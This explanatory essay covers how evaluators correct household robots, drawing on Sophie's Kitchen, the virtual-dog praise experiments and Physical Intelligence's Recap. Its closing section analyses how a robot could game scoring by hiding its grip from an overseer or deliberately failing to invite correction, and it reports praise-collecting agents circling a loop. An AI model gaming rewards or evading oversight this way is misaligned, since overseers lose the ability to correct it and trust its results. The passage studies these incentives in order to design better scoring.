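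Gillen's objection also affects how an evaluator should interpret a drop in the number of flags. The robot may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have stopped noticing or reporting them. The evaluator can check by planting mistakes. If the evaluator stains 20 rugs in places the robot is due to clean, and the robot reports 18 of the stains, it is catching about 90% of such stains. Nine flags for real stains would then suggest there were about ten. This estimate applies only to the kinds of mistake the evaluator thought to plant.

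## How a visible mistake becomes a correction

Flags and spot checks show the evaluator that something went wrong, but the robot still has to learn what to do differently, and a low final score is little help. *π*0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for controlling robots, gives the example of a robot making espresso. The robot has to lock the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, into the machine. If it picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle, it struggles to insert it later. A score of zero for the failed espresso doesn't identify the grasp as the mistake or show how the robot should have held the handle.

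### What each kind of feedback rules out

Suppose a robot has to get dried egg out of a rug in five steps: scraping, applying a cleaner, wetting, blotting and rinsing. It can do each step in four ways, only one of which works, so only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences is right. On its first attempt, the robot gets the scraping and the cleaner right but then uses hot water, which sets the egg.

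The table compares four responses to this attempt. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so the robot needs 10 bits to find the right sequence.

| Feedback | What the robot can infer | Sequences left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final score of "failed" | This exact sequence doesn't work | 1,023 | 0.001 |
| A mark on the first faulty step | The scraping and the cleaner were right, and hot water was wrong | 48 | 4.4 |
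| A demonstration of the right step | The scraping and the cleaner were right, and the next step needs cold water | 16 | 6 |
| A spoken correction: "Use cold water, both here and for the rinse" | The same, and the rinse needs cold water too | 4 | 8 |

The robot needs more than 500 attempts on average if it learns only whether it passed or failed, 8.5 if the evaluator marks the first faulty step each time, and 4.75 if the evaluator demonstrates that step.

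More informative feedback requires more of both the evaluator and the robot. An evaluator can mark a step as wrong just by recognising the mistake, but to demonstrate the correct step, they have to know how to do it and be able to. The robot then has to work out which details of the demonstration matter, such as whether the water has to be cold or the jug has to be blue. Spoken feedback can specify those details and cover steps the robot hasn't reached yet, but only if the robot understands it.

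Some final scores are more informative than this. A robot can learn more from "The stain is fainter than last time" than from "failed", and real tasks often have several good solutions. A computer can also work out which steps helped by comparing many scored attempts, as in Jia and colleagues' theorem, but the robot then has to fail many times to learn what it could have learned from one remark.

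### Praise for what comes next

People don't always give the kind of feedback that a learner's software expects. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab studied this in 2005 and 2006 with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*). Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

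The players could only guide Sophie by using the mouse to send a score between −1 and 1, either about the situation in general or about a particular object. Sophie learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which treated every score as a response to what Sophie had just done.

All but one of the players successfully taught the task, but many used the scores in a way the software couldn't interpret. Fifteen of the 18 praised the bowl or the tray while it was empty on the shelf. They were probably trying to get Sophie to pick it up, since an empty bowl or tray on the shelf isn't a step towards a cake. If Sophie had just put the flour back on the shelf, praise that meant "use the bowl next" would have taught it to put the flour back.

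The players also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their scores positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of the training, before Sophie was doing well. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues also suspect that players gave up on blame because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Similarly, many players stopped sending scores about particular objects once they noticed that such scores had no special effect. A learner that doesn't seem to respond to corrections may receive fewer of them.

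In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal gave players a separate way to direct Sophie's attention. When a player right-clicked on an object, Sophie chose among the actions that involved that object. Before acting, Sophie also looked for a second at the object of each action it was considering, so a long hesitation showed the player that it was unsure. Thomaz and colleagues also planned to have Sophie respond to blame by undoing its last action where possible.

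A follow-up experiment compared players who could give guidance with players who could only praise and blame. Sophie learned the task in fewer attempts and with fewer failures with guidance. The players had been trying to give guidance all along, but the original software treated it as a score.

### Why collecting praise is a misreading

Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she takes the praise as a sign that sharing is worthwhile, she may keep sharing when he leaves the room, but if she shares only to get the praise, she has no reason to continue. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue that praise and blame work best as information about the value of an action. A learner that treats praise as a reward to collect can learn something quite different from what the teacher intended.

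Earlier experiments had shown how this happens. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person watched 24 moves, covering every move a dog could make, and responded to each on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

Most people praised steps along the path and scolded steps into the garden, but the scolding was too mild to cancel out the praise. A dog could walk up the path, cut back through the garden to where it started, and gain points overall. This six-step loop earned an average of 1.2 points, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a positive total. A dog that wanted as much praise as possible would keep circling and never go into the house.

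Most participants believed that dogs value praise. When asked, 92% said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days, and on the last day the dog walked the loop. By then people were giving less praise for correct steps, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total.

The dogs in those experiments followed a script. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) replaced them with programs that learned from the feedback. They ran three experiments with 180 people each. Some programs treated feedback as evidence about which route the teacher wanted, and the others chose actions to maximize the praise they received.

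People could teach both kinds of program to stay on the path. The programs that inferred what the teacher meant also learned easily to go into the house, but those that collected praise often didn't, because they went back over the path to earn more. The teachers didn't respond by giving less praise for the intermediate steps. Although people didn't naturally teach this way, the praise-collecting programs did learn the task in simulations where an artificial teacher rewarded only arrival at the house and punished wrong moves.

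This is another reason to score each action without credit for later results. In the 2015 analysis, the two kinds of learner can behave differently only if the praise collector takes future praise into account. If the dog judges each step only by that step's own score, a scolded step into the garden is a bad step, however much praise the dog could earn afterwards.

That wouldn't solve every misunderstanding. Of the 39 people in the first experiment, 17 tended to praise any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house. A learner that judged each step only by the score for that step would have little reason to walk toward the house. The evaluator has to make clear whether praise means "this is allowed" or "this is what to do next".

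*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports that people expect harmless punishments that convey a message to work as well as harmful ones. They also expect a learner to learn more when the message is easy to work out. The experiments measured what people believe about punishment, not how much anyone learned from it, but the distinction between a punishment's harm and its message is useful for the cleaning robot. A 10-point penalty for hiding a stain is an incentive, so its size matters. If the robot uses hot water because it doesn't know to use cold, a larger penalty won't give it that information.

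### Robots that learn from people taking over

Physical Intelligence has trained robots with several of these kinds of feedback at once. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Recap, which they used to train a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then attempts the task, sometimes while an expert watches and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake. The expert's movements show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations seldom do.

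People also label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second model learns from these labels to predict how many more steps the robot will need to finish, and it gives a very poor score if the robot is likely to fail. If the prediction improves by more than a set amount after an action, the method labels that action as good. This lets the method trace a failed insertion back to a bad grasp. Every action in an expert's correction is labeled "good" automatically. The robot's model then trains on all the actions, good and bad, with their labels, and when the robot is working, the model receives an instruction to produce good actions.

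| Task | Attempts used for improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Over 90% success, and 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assemble and label boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at both folding and labelling, and twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600, without corrections | 97% success |

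Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for both espresso and the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. The success rate for espresso passed 90%.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed. The table doesn't compare the same robot trained on the same task with and without them, and performance improved on two of the three tasks without any. The collar test suggests that final results can be enough to remove a specific mistake if the robot can make 1,200 attempts and the evaluator can see the mistake at the end, as with a collar that faces down.

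Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly for large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. Taking over from the robot disrupts the work, and a person can't easily demonstrate subtle improvements such as a slightly faster movement, so the robot learns those from practice.

A newer model from the same company can also use spoken corrections. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, without ever taking over its arms. After several such sessions, the company trained another model to give those instructions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

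Sometimes the instructions need correcting. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* reports that an early air fryer experiment succeeded only 5% of the time. The researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, and the success rate rose to 95%. An evaluator who saw only the first score might have concluded that the robot couldn't use an air fryer.

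This will matter more as people outside the laboratory train robots. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers use a trial service to adapt its latest models with data from their own robots. Many of those developers will know less than the company's experts about which corrections help.

### Showing why the robot failed

An evaluator can see that a robot has failed to pick up a mug without knowing why. The grip may have been weak, or the robot may not have recognised the mug because all the mugs in its training were white and this one has a picture on it. An owner who doesn't know might demonstrate the same grip again and again, which wouldn't help.

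Andi Peng and colleagues at MIT and other universities proposed a solution in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023). After a failure, their system searches for a change to the scene that would have let the robot succeed, and shows it to the user. It might show that the robot would have picked up the mug if the mug had been white. The user can then say that the colour of a mug doesn't matter. The system makes many copies of a demonstration of the task, changing only the colour, and trains the robot on them. If it varies the pattern as well, ten colours and five patterns turn one demonstration into 50.

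In simulated tasks, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations from the user than they did with other methods. The user can't see that the picture on the mug caused the failure, so the system identifies the cause. The user then explains that people want their mugs picked up whatever is printed on them, which the robot hadn't learned.

The system can test this kind of explanation, unlike a robot's own report of a possible mistake. If it changes the colour in a simulation and the robot still fails, colour wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one. But the system can consider only the features it can change. If the mug slipped because its handle was greasy and the simulation has no grease, the user may get a misleading explanation or none.

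### When correction fails

Some mistakes can't be undone. In Sophie's Kitchen, Sophie could respond to blame by putting down a spoon it had just picked up, but putting the eggs in the oven ended the attempt immediately. A correction after that can help only with the next cake. To save the current one, the player has to step in before Sophie acts, and they have time to do so because Sophie tends to look at the objects it is considering. A robot that is confidently wrong doesn't hesitate, so the evaluator may have to require a pause before any action the robot can't undo.

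Corrections can also be wrong. Because Amin and colleagues label every correction as good, an expert who takes over and grips the portafilter badly teaches the robot to do the same. They acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

A mark on the wrong step can do more harm than no mark. Suppose the evaluator of the egg-stained rug doesn't notice the hot water and blames the blotting, because that is when the egg failed to come out. A robot that fully trusts the mark will keep using hot water and change only the blotting and rinsing, which leaves 12 sequences to try, none of which works. It would do better to treat the mark as evidence that might be wrong, as the more successful programs in the 2019 dog-training experiments did, and to reconsider the earlier steps when everything else fails.

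Finally, a robot might learn to avoid the correction instead of the mistake. Suppose a coffee is worth 10 points. With a good grip on the portafilter, the robot has an 80% chance of making one, and with a bad grip it has a 20% chance. An expert who takes over after a bad grip succeeds 95% of the time.

| How the evaluator scores a takeover | Robot's score after a bad grip if the expert takes over | Robot's average score after a bad grip if nobody does |
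|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 0 | 2 |
| By the finished coffee | 9.5 on average | 2 |
| By what the robot would probably have achieved alone | 2 | 2 |

If a takeover counts as a failure, the robot gains 2 points by blocking the expert's view of its grip. If the robot gets credit for the coffee the expert makes, it scores 9.5 for gripping badly and waiting for help, more than the 8 it would average with a good grip. Some agents in Hudson's experiments similarly made mistakes in order to be corrected.

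Scoring the takeover by the robot's own prospects avoids both problems. A bad grip then lowers the robot's score by 6 points compared with a good one, whether or not anyone steps in, so the robot has a reason to improve its grip and no reason to avoid or invite help. Hudson's rewritten goal similarly scores a robot by its expected result without the correction. The evaluator would need a good estimate of the 20%, which a model like Recap's progress predictor might provide. These incentives are a prediction, and the closest evidence for them comes from the virtual dogs that circled for praise. Nobody has yet tested which way of scoring a takeover makes household robots easiest to correct.
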